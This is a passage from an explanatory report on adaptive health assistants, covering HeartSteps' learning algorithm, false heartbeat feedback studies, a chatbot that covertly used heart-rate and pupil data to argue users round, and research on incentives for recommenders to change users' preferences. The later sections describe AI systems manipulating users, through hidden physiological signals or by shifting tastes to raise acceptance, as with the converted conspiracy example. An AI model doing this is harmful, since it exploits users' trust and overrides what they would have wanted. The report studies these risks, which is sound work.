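A plain bandit would send a suggestion with a probability equal to its current confidence that the extra reward is above zero. That rule takes no account of fatigue. A prompt that adds a few steps now and makes the next ten prompts less effective would look like a success. Four of the five earlier learning apps that Liao and colleagues review had this limitation, because they counted only the immediate reward. HeartSteps V2 therefore keeps a "dosage" score of recent prompts:

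$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + (1 \text{ if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision, otherwise } 0)$$

A prompt loses half its weight in this score after 13 or 14 decisions, or just under three days. If the app sent something at every opportunity, the score would climb towards 20. The algorithm uses the score to estimate how much a prompt now will cost in later steps, and sends the prompt only as often as it is confident that the immediate gain exceeds that cost. (Counting later rewards can also give an algorithm a reason to change the user, which is a separate problem.)

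The designers also kept the probability of a suggestion between 20% and 80% whenever the user was available, however confident the algorithm became. A user for whom prompts always seemed to work would still get no prompt at one decision in five, chosen at random. This lowers the reward a little but lets researchers fairly compare prompting with not prompting for as long as the app runs.

### Did the app personalise, or was it luck?

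An algorithm that makes random choices and learns from noisy data can seem to have discovered something about a person when it hasn't. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for this error in the algorithm's forecasts of whether a suggestion would help, using 90 days of HeartSteps data from 91 users. For one user, the forecasts favoured sending a suggestion throughout, and a chart of them looks like clear evidence that the app had learned what works on that person.

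Of the 63 users with enough reliable data, 18 had such one-sided forecasts, in favour of prompts or against them at least 90% of the time. To find out how many users would have them by luck, the researchers built a simulated copy of each user from that person's own records, removed any effect of the prompts, and ran the learning algorithm on the copies. They repeated the whole trial 500 times. In about 20% of these trials, the number of users with one-sided forecasts was more extreme than 18, so on this test luck could account for the apparent personalisation.

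The result changes when forecasts for and against prompts are counted separately. Of the 18 users, 17 had forecasts in favour of prompts and one had forecasts against them. In the simulated trials, where prompts were useless, the algorithm often ended up with forecasts against them, and none of the 500 trials produced 17 or more users with forecasts in favour. Ghosh and colleagues also compared each of the 18 users with simulated copies of that user, and found that luck was an unlikely explanation for 13 users' results but a plausible one for the other five.

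This is fairly good evidence that the algorithm detected something real in some users, though the researchers call their method exploratory and split the directions only to refine the first result. What it detected for those 17 people was also rather simple, namely that a suggestion nearly always beat silence. Finer personalisation would mean learning when a suggestion helps a particular person. Ghosh and colleagues tested three features of the situation for this:

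- **Variability.** For 39 of 60 users, the forecast depended consistently on whether the person's steps at that time of day had recently varied more than usual. Most of these forecasts were higher when the steps had been steadier.
- **Location.** For 7 of 12 users, the forecast depended consistently on whether the person was at home or work, or somewhere else.
- **Engagement.** For 4 of 43 users, the forecast depended consistently on how much the person had used the app the day before.

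The counts for variability and location were higher than in any simulated trial. The count for engagement was lower than chance alone tended to produce, although the designers had expected engagement to matter. If the app had told these four users that it had adjusted to how often they opened it, that would have been true, but the adjustment would probably have been a response to noise.

The simulations also rely on the same linear formula as the algorithm and assume that the effect of a suggestion stays constant over time, whereas the first trial had found a decline. They treat nearly all of a user's circumstances as fixed, although a prompt that gets someone out of the house changes their location. The analysis doesn't establish that learning made anyone walk more. Testing that would require giving some users suggestions from the learning algorithm and others the same number at random.

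### Learning from a written record

*Affective Agent* (Mun, Wan and Janapa Reddi, 2026) describes a system of the same name, designed to run on wearable hardware. A small language model makes every decision, and its weights never change for an individual user. The system stores everything it learns about that user in a memory that the model reads before deciding, rather than keeping odds for each action. Google's Coach Notes are a similar memory, though they aren't known to record whether a suggestion worked.

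The system is meant to adjust a room's lighting, temperature and sound to suit the person in it. In each five-minute window, ordinary software summarises the wearer's physiological signals, including heart rate and skin conductance, and records how reliable they are. Three trained classifiers estimate stress, mental load and comfort with the temperature. The language model receives all this, plus the user's schedule, the state of the room and the memory. It writes an assessment, checks it against the user's history, and chooses whether to intervene, wait or abstain. Separate software then checks that the action is safe and updates the memory.

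The system's short-term memory holds the last five interventions, with the situation and the body's response to each. Its long-term memory holds generalisations, for instance that cooler air has usually helped this person during demanding work. A new user gets default settings for the first two days. Patterns in the user's own responses then start to influence decisions, but they count as a learned preference only after at least 20 pieces of feedback and five days of activity. The system can still revise a learned preference if later evidence contradicts it.

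If Ruth wore such a device, one entry might record that on Tuesday evening, while she was tense, the lights turned warmer and her pulse fell. Three similar entries would make warmer light a likely choice next time, even if her pulse had fallen because she had sat down. Requiring 20 pieces of feedback guards against hasty conclusions but doesn't correct this mistake, because repeating a biased comparison only makes it look more certain. HeartSteps avoids the mistake by sometimes staying silent at random. In its tests, Affective Agent always took the model's most likely answer, so it never tried the alternative at random.

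Mun and colleagues report testing this system only on simulated data. They invented 14 users aged 20 to 30 and based their bodily responses partly on earlier laboratory recordings. Across 1,600 decisions, two versions of the system, built on different language models, chose correctly between intervening, waiting and abstaining 78% and 81% of the time, compared with 48% for a controller with fixed rules.

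Removing the memory from the first of these versions lowered its accuracy in deciding whether to act only from 78% to 73%, but its accuracy in picking the right kind of change, such as light instead of temperature, fell from 86% to 61%. The model's stated confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. The two differed by about 30 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for the fixed rules.

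The simulator also defined the correct answers, partly from the outcomes of earlier interventions and the stage the user's preferences had reached, so a model without memory was bound to do worse. It is still unknown whether such a memory helps with real people, who may reject a change because of their mood or want something different when they have company. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator leaves such things out.

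### Do personalised prompts wear off?

A more personal message might not lose its effect as quickly as those in HeartSteps did. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested videos that put each participant's face onto a fitter person doing an exercise. Participants watched this ideal version of themselves before doing the exercise until they could not continue. The exercises were crunches and wall-sits (holding a sitting position against a wall). The videos used no bodily signals, and no algorithm adjusted them to a participant's responses.

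A one-week trial with 28 people also tested encouragement spoken in a clone of each participant's own voice, but this had no reliable benefit. Some participants found the recordings funny or distracting. The researchers then followed 31 people for four weeks, giving some the videos and others plain instructions.

In the last week, the video group's improvement since the first day was still greater than the comparison group's, by 31 percentage points for wall-sits and 28 for crunches. But the video group had gained most of this lead early on. After about two weeks, its improvement slowed towards the comparison group's pace, and in the final week the two groups improved at about the same rate. Interest in the exercises rose sharply, peaked between the fifth and seventh days, and then fell towards the comparison group's level, but participants' confidence in their ability to exercise tended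 to rise over the month.

These results don't contradict the decline in HeartSteps, because the two studies measured different things. HeartSteps measured how much each new prompt changed people's activity in the next half-hour. The study by He and colleagues measured strength and endurance, which build up with training and last for a while after enthusiasm fades. In both studies, the stimulus seems to have lost some of its effect within weeks.

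The evidence from the video trial is also limited. Only 15 of the 31 participants were still active at the end. The researchers paid people for each full week, and several participants said the exercises were unrelated to their fitness goals. The comparison group had no daily video, so the video group's lead could have come from seeing a good demonstration every day, regardless of whose face it showed. The trial tested whether the videos' effect fades, but not whether personalisation makes it fade more slowly.

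### What step counts leave out

HeartSteps shows that a well-timed message can change what people do in the next half-hour, and that an algorithm can identify some of the people such messages work on. Neither finding shows whether those people came to want to walk. Ruth might go for a walk because the message reminded her of something she enjoys, because she feels obliged to obey it, or because she wants it off her screen. The reward is the same in all three cases, so the algorithm would learn to send the message again.

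Even the shrinking effect is ambiguous about what she wants. The trial measured the difference between the steps people took after a prompt and the steps they took when no prompt was sent. That difference shrinks if people stop responding to prompts, but it also shrinks if they come to like walking and start going out without being asked. Liao and colleagues found lower step counts after periods of heavy prompting, which is evidence against the second explanation. A clearer test would be to stop the prompts for some weeks, see how much people walked, and ask them whether they missed the prompts or the walks.

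He and colleagues come closer to measuring what people want. They asked participants in the video group how much they wished to be like the figure on the screen, and this wish grew steadily over the four weeks. They conclude that participants had adopted the ideal self as their own standard. That may be right, but the comparison group had no such figure to rate, and the rise could partly reflect who stayed in the study.

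A newer HeartSteps trial deliberately tries to change how people feel about being active. According to *ADAPT Micro-Randomized Trial*, an entry on the clinical trial listing site DecenTrialz, some of the app's prompts are designed to trigger positive feelings and link them with being active, while others draw attention to what makes activity rewarding in itself. People who join a trial to become more active may welcome this. Such prompts would also give researchers a reason to record how much people like walking as well as how far they walk. If designers then used that liking as the reward, as *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* envisages for HeartSteps, the algorithm would score higher whenever it made a user like walking more.

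## Do bodily signals give an assistant more influence over feelings and choices?

An assistant with access to Ruth's pulse can use it to influence her in two ways. It can show her the reading, with a message such as "Your heart rate is higher than usual tonight", and let her interpret it. Or it can hide the reading and use it to choose its words, such as by sounding firmer whenever her pulse rises. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied the effects of showing people such readings. Research on covert use is much newer, and the evidence on chatbots comes mainly from one experiment with 24 people.

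Most experiments that show people readings of their own bodies use false readings. If Ruth's pulse really rises and her watch shows the increase, a change in her mood could come from the pulse or from the message. If researchers invented the reading, the message is more likely to be the cause. The experiments described first used recordings, vibrating devices and scores on a screen, and none involved a conversational assistant.

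### False heartbeats and attraction

In 1966, the psychologist Stuart Valins showed 60 male students pictures of partly undressed women while a tape played a beat that sped up, slowed down or held steady. He told some of the men that they were hearing their own hearts and others that the sound was noise. *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review of 25 studies, reports that the men found the pictures most attractive when the beat sped up and least attractive when it held steady. Men who thought the sound was noise gave lower ratings.

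Valins believed that the men heard their hearts react to a picture, assumed they must like it, and then persuaded themselves by finding reasons to. In these early studies, the preferences lasted for up to five weeks. In *Persistent effects of information about internal reactions*, Valins (2005) also concludes that telling participants afterwards that the heartbeats were part of a deception was ineffective as a debriefing.

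The basic result has held up fairly well. Sun and colleagues list five later studies of attraction, each with 36 to 80 participants. In all five, an accelerating heartbeat led to higher ratings than a steady one. Their results conflict on whether a slowing heartbeat raises or lowers the ratings.

It is less clear that the participants' feelings changed. Beck, Elliott and colleagues (1988) argue in *False physiological feedback and emotion* that participants gave the answers the experimenters seemed to want. The researchers ran four experiments, the last two with 17 variations of the instructions, pictures and feedback. In the final experiment, the only people who rated the pictures with feedback more highly were those who said they were supposed to.

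Another possibility is that a changing sound makes people pay more attention to whatever is in front of them. Stern and colleagues, one of the teams in the review, told some participants that the sound had nothing to do with their hearts but asked them to listen to it anyway. These participants still gave higher ratings when the sound sped up. But later work by Oliver suggested that attention alone was not enough and that people had to believe they were hearing their own reactions.

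The effect also occurs with unpleasant pictures. In *An examination of the roles played by meaning of feedback*, Parkinson and Manstead showed 43 students pictures of skin diseases. The students rated the pictures as more unpleasant when the accompanying sound sped up. An accelerating beat therefore seems to strengthen both pleasant and unpleasant reactions.

Attempts to change fear have been less reliable. Valins and a colleague showed people pictures of snakes while playing false heartbeats that suggested the snakes did not frighten them. *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior* reports a partial replication that added an untreated group and a group led to believe that the snakes did affect them. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure of fear.

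### A slow pulse on the wrist

Costa, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *EmotionCheck*, turned this research into a wrist-worn device that vibrates subtly, like a slow pulse. They tested it on 67 people who had to give a presentation. Some felt no vibration, and some felt one that matched their real heart rate. The others felt 60 pulses a minute, which the researchers either described as the person's heart rate or left unexplained.

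People who believed that the slow pulse was their own reported less anxiety than those who felt nothing and those who felt their real heart rate. But the review by Sun and colleagues lists no significant difference between this group and people who felt the same slow vibration without an explanation. A slow rhythm on the skin may be soothing whatever the wearer thinks it is, so the experiment doesn't establish that a false belief about the body caused the lower anxiety.

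In a second study of vibration, Azevedo and colleagues gave some of their 52 participants a vibration that pulsed 20% slower than their resting heart rate while they prepared a speech. These participants reported less anxiety and had lower skin conductance than those who received no vibration. The skin conductance result is harder to attribute to a wish to please the experimenter, since few people can lower their skin conductance on request. However, this study has a similar gap, because it did not include a faster or unexplained vibration for comparison.

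Rohrmann and colleagues ran the study closest to Ruth's case, in which a coach tells her what her readings suggest. They told men facing a public speaking task how aroused their bodies were, but did not base these comments on real measurements. Men who heard reassuring comments reported the least anxiety and men who heard alarming ones the most, although these differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yet heart rate changed most in the reassured men, so reassurance may lower the anxiety people report without calming the heart.

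Accurate readings can also influence people. Chittaro put 108 people through a virtual-reality evacuation of a burning building. Those who heard a heartbeat linked to their own had higher skin conductance than those who had the same alarming sights and sounds without the heartbeat, but they did not report significantly more anxiety. Telch and colleagues found the opposite effect in 54 students with a fear of enclosed spaces. Students who heard tones that followed their real heart rate during half an hour in a small chamber were less afraid afterwards than those who heard steady tones or none, perhaps because they heard their hearts settle.

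Other studies found weaker effects or none. In one, false heartbeats made no difference during a speech but did affect anxiety in a later speech. In another, a slower heartbeat made a film of dental treatment less unpleasant for men but not for women. Sun and colleagues rated only four of the 25 studies as good, 19 as fair and two as poor.

In 17 of the 25 studies, the feedback had no connection with the participant's body. This suggests that much of the influence comes from people's trust in the measurement, and that a company could exploit Ruth's trust in the watch even if its sensor didn't work.

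### When the feeling and the pulse move apart

In *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, Parrotta, Bach and colleagues (2026) recorded people's heart activity as they waited for pain. Before each painful electric shock to the skin, 34 participants listened for a minute to what they believed was their own heartbeat, played faster than, slower than or at the same rate as their real one. They then rated the pain.

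The shocks felt more intense after the faster heartbeat sound than after the slower one (*d* = 0.57, where *d* is the average difference divided by how much that difference varied between people). The participants' own hearts beat more slowly during the faster sound (*d* = 0.36). If these differences follow a bell curve, about 72% of people would feel more pain after the faster sound and about 64% would have a slower pulse during it.

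Parrotta and colleagues explain the slower pulse as preparation for a threat. The heart usually slows when a person expects pain and speeds up once the pain arrives. On this account, hearing a racing heartbeat through the headphones led people to expect worse pain, which slowed their own hearts.

For comparison, another 29 people heard an ordinary tone that sped up or slowed down in the same way. The faster tone neither increased their pain nor slowed their hearts, relative to the slower one. The sounds' effects on heart rate and pain intensity differed significantly between the two groups, though their effects on the unpleasantness of the pain did not. This makes it less likely that the tempo alone explains the results.

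The heart-rate finding also gives some reason to doubt that participants were trying to please the experimenters, because someone acting the part would probably not know that the heart slows before an expected shock. But the finding needs to be replicated, because its *p*-value was 0.046, only just below the conventional threshold of 0.05, and six of the earlier studies reviewed by Sun and colleagues found no significant effect of heartbeat feedback on real heart rate.

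If the finding holds, an assistant that learns from a user's pulse could misjudge the effect of its messages. Suppose it tells Ruth that her heart is racing before a dental appointment and then measures her pulse. Her pulse may fall because she now expects the treatment to hurt more. An assistant that treated a lower pulse as a sign of calm would record the message as a success and might send it again.

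### Step counts and sleep scores

Millions of people check a step count or a sleep score, while headphones that play a heartbeat are unusual. Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, tested false step counts on 162 adults who wore an Apple Watch for five weeks. A step count is a log of behaviour, and the watch did not adapt to its wearer.

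The participants went a week without a step count, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups. One group saw an accurate count, one saw a count 40% too low (4,200 for someone who walked 7,000 steps), and one saw a count 40% too high. The fourth saw an accurate count and took a short online course on how beliefs about exercise can affect health.

Compared with people who saw their true step count, those shown the falsely low count had a lower opinion of their own activity, ate less healthily and felt worse. Their self-esteem and mental health scores fell, while their blood pressure and heart rate rose. The inflated count had little effect. Actual step counts did not change in any group.

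Zahrt and colleagues call these results preliminary. They measured many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that some differences arose by chance. They advise readers to look for consistent patterns, and the low-count group's results do form one. A month of daily exposure also resembles ordinary use much more closely than a few minutes in a laboratory does.

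A single bad score seems to matter less, at least to healthy people. In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) had 54 healthy sleepers keep a sleep diary for a week. They then emailed each person an invented sleep score, either 92 out of 100 with a smiling face or 22 out of 100 with an unhappy one.

The score had no detectable effect on racing thoughts at bedtime, anxiety or sleep over the following week. People who received the bad score reported sleeping eight minutes longer than before, and those who received the good score reported sleeping 13 minutes longer. Only 46 people provided complete data, and they saw the score only once, so seeing a poor score every morning could still have an effect.

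People who already worry about their sleep may be more vulnerable. Robson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) gave people with insomnia sham feedback that appeared to come from a sleep tracker. Those given bad feedback felt sleepier and more tired than those given good feedback, and reported functioning worse during the day. Ruth, who sleeps badly and checks her watch every morning, is more like these people than the healthy sleepers.

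Even wearing a sensor may change how people feel. Vasta, Andrao and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of wearing a heart rate monitoring wristband*, randomly gave some visitors to an Italian art museum a wristband and told them it would record their emotional responses. Before receiving any feedback about their bodies, these visitors reported more pleasant emotions than those without a wristband. They also remembered the exhibition better at least six days later. The analysis left out 18 of the 70 participants because they had not completed the follow-up. Thirteen of the 18 had not worn a wristband, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. Because wearing a sensor may itself have an effect, a fair test of an adaptive assistant must give everyone the same device.

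### Beliefs about smoking

Beck and Davis (1982), in *The Effects of False Physiological Feedback and Subject Relevance upon Belief Acceptance*, studied something closer to persuasion than moods or ratings of pictures. They showed 240 students, half of them smokers, a five-minute slide show against smoking. Some heard a false heartbeat that rose to a low, moderate or high peak. Some also saw a false meter that classified their reactions as pleasant or unpleasant.

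The researchers scored agreement with ten statements from the slides out of a total of 50. Among non-smokers who saw no meter, the average was 38.8 without a heartbeat and between 42.5 and 44.1 with one. Smokers' average was lower with a heartbeat (about 40) than without one (44.3), but this difference was not statistically significant. An unpleasant meter reading without a heartbeat did significantly reduce smokers' agreement.

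Beck and Davis suggest that people rely on a reading when a subject matters little to them and resist it when the subject is personal. Each average came from only 8 to 11 people, so this reversal could be unreliable. If it's real, a message about Ruth's pulse might influence her choice between two breathing exercises but have less effect, or the opposite effect, on whether she leaves her choir.

### A chatbot that used hidden readings

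In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested the covert use of bodily signals in persuasion. Their 24 participants, recruited through a university in Australia, wore a virtual reality headset with built-in sensors for heart rate and pupil size. They wore it throughout, so they could not see or feel whether the chatbot was receiving their data.

Each participant rated 20 statements on subjects such as education, social media and the cost of living, and chose four on which they had a clear opinion. They then discussed each one aloud with the chatbot for six to eight minutes. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo, argued against their view in replies of no more than two sentences. GPT-4 Turbo was an old model by 2026, and a newer one might behave differently.

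In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received data after each of the participant's turns showing how much their heart rate and pupil size had varied during that turn, along with their resting averages. The researchers instructed the chatbot to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its argument without mentioning the signals. In the other two conversations, they removed both the data and these instructions.

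Participants had the first two conversations before they knew about the sensing. Only one of them used sensing, and whether it came first or second varied between people. Participants then rated how persuasive the chatbot had been on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.33 without sensing and 3.75 with it. The difference of 1.42 points is large (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17), although even the higher average was slightly below the middle of the scale.

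Across all four conversations, people also shifted towards the chatbot's position more often with sensing (25 of 47 conversations, or 53%) than without it (12 of 46, or 26%). These counts exclude three conversations in which the person started from a neutral position. People moved further from the chatbot's position in six conversations in each condition. On average, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points on the seven-point scale. The confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be negligible or close to twice the estimate.

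This design avoids one weakness of the false-heartbeat studies. Before the disclosure, participants did not know which conversation used their signals, so they could hardly have raised their ratings to suit the researchers' theory. The comparison is good evidence that the version with sensing was more persuasive on the day, but the reason is harder to establish.

### Signals or instructions?

The version with sensing had two extra ingredients, the bodily data and the instructions to infer a state and adapt. Wei and colleagues had examined these separately in a preliminary test, using 63 statements that five people had made while their heart rates were elevated. Four researchers who did not know how each reply had been produced judged whether the chatbot had adapted to the speaker's emotion. They reported adaptation in the following shares of 252 judgements:

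| | With instructions to use the signals | Without those instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **With bodily data** | 99.6% | 2.8% |
| **Without bodily data** | 15.1% | 7.1% |

The chatbot rarely adapted visibly unless it had both the bodily signals and instructions to act on them. This is only weak evidence that the signals mattered, because the judges were looking for signs of adaptation, and the test did not measure whether the adaptation was accurate or persuasive. A model given numbers and told to act on them will probably write as if it has detected an emotion, even if the numbers are wrong, so a stranger's heart data might have scored just as highly.

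The main experiment had no condition with such sham signals, and none with instructions to judge the person's mood from their words alone. Its results therefore have at least three possible explanations. The signals may have helped the chatbot respond to each person at the right moment. Receiving numbers of any kind may have led it to write more emotionally or confidently. Or the instruction to choose a tone may have improved its arguments regardless of the data.

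The conversation records give some support to the explanations based on style. With sensing, an average of 68% of the chatbot's replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% without it. Conversations with sensing were also about three-quarters of a turn shorter. People may find a debater who makes assertions more persuasive than one who keeps asking questions, and a designer could produce that change in style with one line of instructions and no sensor. Wei and colleagues did not test whether the change in style caused the higher ratings.

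The chatbot may also have been unable to learn much from these signals. Each measurement covered the time when the participant was speaking, and speaking can itself raise the heart rate. Wei and colleagues describe the data as ambiguous context and do not claim that the chatbot recognised emotions correctly.

The small sample adds uncertainty. Each participant discussed a different subject in each conversation, so the subjects could explain some of the difference. The researchers also measured opinions immediately after each conversation, and a one-point shift after seven minutes of argument may disappear by the following week.

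### After participants learned about the sensing

Before the third conversation, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size. It received these data in only one of the two remaining conversations. Participants had previously rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive when it had the data. After the announcement, the difference fell to 0.33 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

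Ratings also fell whether or not the sensing was on. Adjusted for sensing, the averages for the four conversations were 2.84, 3.24, 1.96 and 2.12. The sudden drop after the second conversation suggests a reaction to the news more than growing boredom, but the news always came at that point, so the experiment can't separate its effect from the effect of having already argued with a chatbot twice. The averages were also so close to the bottom of the scale that sensing had less room to make a difference.

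However, people's opinions were about as likely to move towards the chatbot's after the disclosure as before it, and the analysis found no clear sign that the effect of sensing on their opinions had weakened. People who know about the sensing may rate the chatbot lower but still be influenced by it. With 24 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction.

People can rate a chatbot as persuasive without changing their opinions. One participant considered the chatbot's points quite valid but kept a strong opinion unchanged. Wei and colleagues also describe studies of charity appeals in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change their decisions about donating. Even if Ruth reliably found her assistant more persuasive, that wouldn't prove it could change what she does on Tuesday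 evenings.

### Compared with other personal data

Researchers have studied persuasion based on personal profiles much more than persuasion based on bodily signals, and their results conflict. Wei and colleagues cite a study by Salvi and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. They also cite work by Matz and colleagues (2024) in which messages matched to people's personalities or values could do better than generic ones. But two large studies, by Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) and Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), found that tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt.

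These findings are easier to reconcile once it is clear what is being compared. A chatbot that uses personal data may beat human opponents because of the data or because it is generally good at arguing. Comparing the same model with and without the data shows how much the data adds. That amount depends on how well the model argues without the data, since personal details may noticeably improve a mediocre argument but add almost nothing to an excellent one.

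*Sensed but Not Told* compared its sensing chatbot with a fairly weak alternative. The version without sensing was told to argue the other side briefly, but not to infer the person's state and choose a tone. The studies that found little benefit from tailoring compared it with strong generic prompts. The advantage of sensing might have been much smaller if the chatbot without sensors had been equally well instructed.

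Still, bodily signals could in principle reveal a user's reactions during a conversation, which a fixed profile can't. A profile might record that Ruth is 41 and values her friends, but her pulse could show that a particular sentence had affected her, even if she said nothing. In *Physiology-based personalization of persuasive technology*, Spelt and colleagues (2022) treat bodily signals as input to a changing model of the user. Wei and colleagues cite that work for its potential benefits, such as coaching that responds to stress or fatigue. Whether current signals are accurate enough for that is still an open question.

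### Separating the signals from the instructions

A better experiment would compare four versions of the same chatbot, with everyone wearing the same headset or watch:

| Version | Instructions to infer a state and adapt | Bodily data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | None |
| Words only | Yes, from what the person says | None |
| Borrowed signals | Yes | Recorded from another participant |
| Live signals | Yes | The person's own, as they speak |

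Comparing the version that uses live signals with the one that uses borrowed signals shows how much the signals contribute, since both have the same instructions and equally realistic numbers. Comparing the plain version with the one that relies on words shows the effect of the instructions alone. To test whether timing matters, researchers could add a version that uses the person's own data from an earlier conversation. These data would still reflect what is typical of that person's body but would have no link to the sentence they had just heard.

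Researchers would also need to assign conversation topics at random and tell a randomly chosen half of the participants about the sensing from the start. Asking participants for their opinions again after a month would show whether the influence lasted, and giving them a real choice to make would show whether it affected their behaviour.

Such an experiment would have to be far larger. The uncertainty in Wei and colleagues' results implies that individual shifts of opinion varied by about 1.2 points. If live signals added half of the 0.57 points the team found, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group, with one conversation per person, for an 80% chance of detecting the added effect.

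The outcome would affect which protections are useful. If the chatbot were clearly more persuasive with live signals than with borrowed ones, withholding the live data would remove the extra influence. If borrowed signals worked just as well, switching off the sensor might not help, because a chatbot with the same instructions could be just as persuasive using other data.

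## Why might an assistant learn to change what its user wants?

Designers who reward an assistant for how much a user likes walking intend it to change what she likes. But a reward meant only to please her can also encourage the assistant to change her. The assistant's suggestions can affect what she wants, and what she wants affects how many later suggestions she accepts. A system that plans ahead can therefore get more suggestions accepted by changing what she wants. A feature of the reward that makes changing the user a way to score higher is called an influence incentive.

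The evidence for this argument comes from formal models and simulated users, and none of it involves bodily signals.

### Ten evenings of walks and videos

Suppose Ruth's assistant suggests either a walk or a video each evening and earns a point whenever she accepts. On the first evening, she would accept a walk with probability 0.5 and a video with probability 0.4. Each video suggestion raises her later chance of accepting a video by 0.1, up to 0.9, while walk suggestions leave both chances unchanged. These figures are invented.

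A system that looks only one evening ahead suggests a walk, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. The next evening her chances are the same, so it suggests another walk. Over ten evenings it can expect 5.0 acceptances. Ten videos do better:

$$0.4+0.5+0.6+0.7+0.8+(5\times 0.9)=7.5$$

A system that plans for all ten evenings therefore suggests videos from the start. On the first evening, suggesting a video gets an average of 0.1 fewer acceptances than suggesting a walk. The system makes up that loss by the end of the third evening and gains on every evening after that.

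The system can do this without any concept of taste. It only has to learn, by trial and error or from a model of how users behave, that repeatedly suggesting videos leads to more acceptances than repeatedly suggesting walks. By the tenth evening Ruth accepts nine in ten of the videos it suggests, and anyone who read only the last week of her log would conclude that the assistant suited her well.

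### The two links

Researchers draw problems like this one as causal influence diagrams. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to work out a system's incentives before anyone builds it. The diagram has a node for the system's decision, one for the quantity it maximises, and others for other facts about the world. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into the decision shows what the system knows when it chooses. The paper's example is a recommender that picks posts to get clicks and can change the user's opinions in the process.

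For Ruth, the decision is the whole plan for ten evenings, and the important path is:

$$\text{suggestions}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{Ruth's taste for videos}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{acceptances}$$

Another arrow runs directly from suggestions to acceptances, because Ruth can accept only what the assistant offers. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) prove that in a diagram with one decision, there can be an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through that thing to the reward. Both links in Ruth's path are therefore necessary for such an incentive. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes them as an ability to influence the user and a motive to do so.

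The path shows that an incentive is possible, but whether there is one depends on the numbers. The formal test compares the system's reward with the reward it would get if it made the same suggestions but Ruth's taste developed as it would have under different ones. If her taste stayed at 0.4, ten videos would earn 4.0. They actually earn 7.5, so 3.5 of the reward comes from the change in her taste. If each video raised her acceptance by only 0.01, ten videos would earn 4.45. Walks would then be the best plan, and the incentive would disappear even though both arrows remained.

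Carey and colleagues doubt that the first link can be cut, because content influences people. They suggest cutting the second by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Ruth's assistant would then receive a reward of 0.4 for every video, even if she grew fonder of videos, so it would suggest walks.

But the model must not itself include the effect of earlier influence. According to *Discovering Agents* (2022), the incentive may survive if developers build the model from past clicks, as they commonly do. In a simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it. Repeatedly seeing the same topic shifted users' tastes, and an accurate recommender shows people the same topic often.

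### Whose preferences should count?

On the first evening, Ruth values ten videos at 4.0 and ten walks at 5.0, so she prefers the walks. If the assistant suggests videos throughout, by the last evening she has watched nine and values ten videos at 9.0 and ten walks still at 5.0, so she prefers the videos. If it suggests walks throughout, she still prefers walks on the last evening. Each plan ends with a user who approves of it, so asking her at the end can't settle which was better.

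Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduced a formal model for such cases. The usual model of planning, a Markov decision process, has states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process lets the reward function change with the person:

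$$M=\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ R_\theta\rangle$$

- ***S*** is the set of states of the world. In Ruth's case, this is how many evenings are left.
- **Θ** is the set of states the person can be in, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Ruth has six, one for each chance of accepting a video from 0.4 to 0.9.
- ***A*** is the set of actions. The assistant can suggest a walk, suggest a video or stay silent.
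- ***T*** gives the probability of the next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the action. A video moves Ruth up one level until she reaches 0.9.
- ***R*<sub>θ</sub>** is the reward function that goes with the person's state θ. A walk is worth 0.5 in all six states, silence is worth 0, and a video is worth anything from 0.4 to 0.9.

The model doesn't specify which of the six reward functions should be used to evaluate a video. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have. Ruth's case is ambiguous because walks are best at 0.4 and videos are best at 0.6 or more.

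They compare eight ways to resolve the ambiguity. The last column of this table applies each one to Ruth, assuming her taste would have stayed at 0.4 without the assistant.

| Notion | Preferences that judge a suggestion | Best plan for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The ones she has that evening | Videos |
| Final reward | The ones she ends up with | Videos |
| Initial reward | The ones she started with | Walks |
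| Natural shifts reward | The ones she would have had without the assistant | Walks |
| Constrained real-time reward | The ones she has that evening, provided the assistant hasn't changed their course | Walks |
| Myopic reward | The ones she has that evening, with no planning ahead | Walks |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All the ones she could come to have | Either |

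Real-time reward and final reward both permit influence that the user would have rejected. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one loses 100 points by his original preferences, and each later one gains 100, so a system that maximises real-time reward over three or more steps converts him. Final reward permits even more influence because it ignores Bob's earlier preferences, so converting him gains points even in a single step. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles final reward, since people rate an answer after it has affected them.

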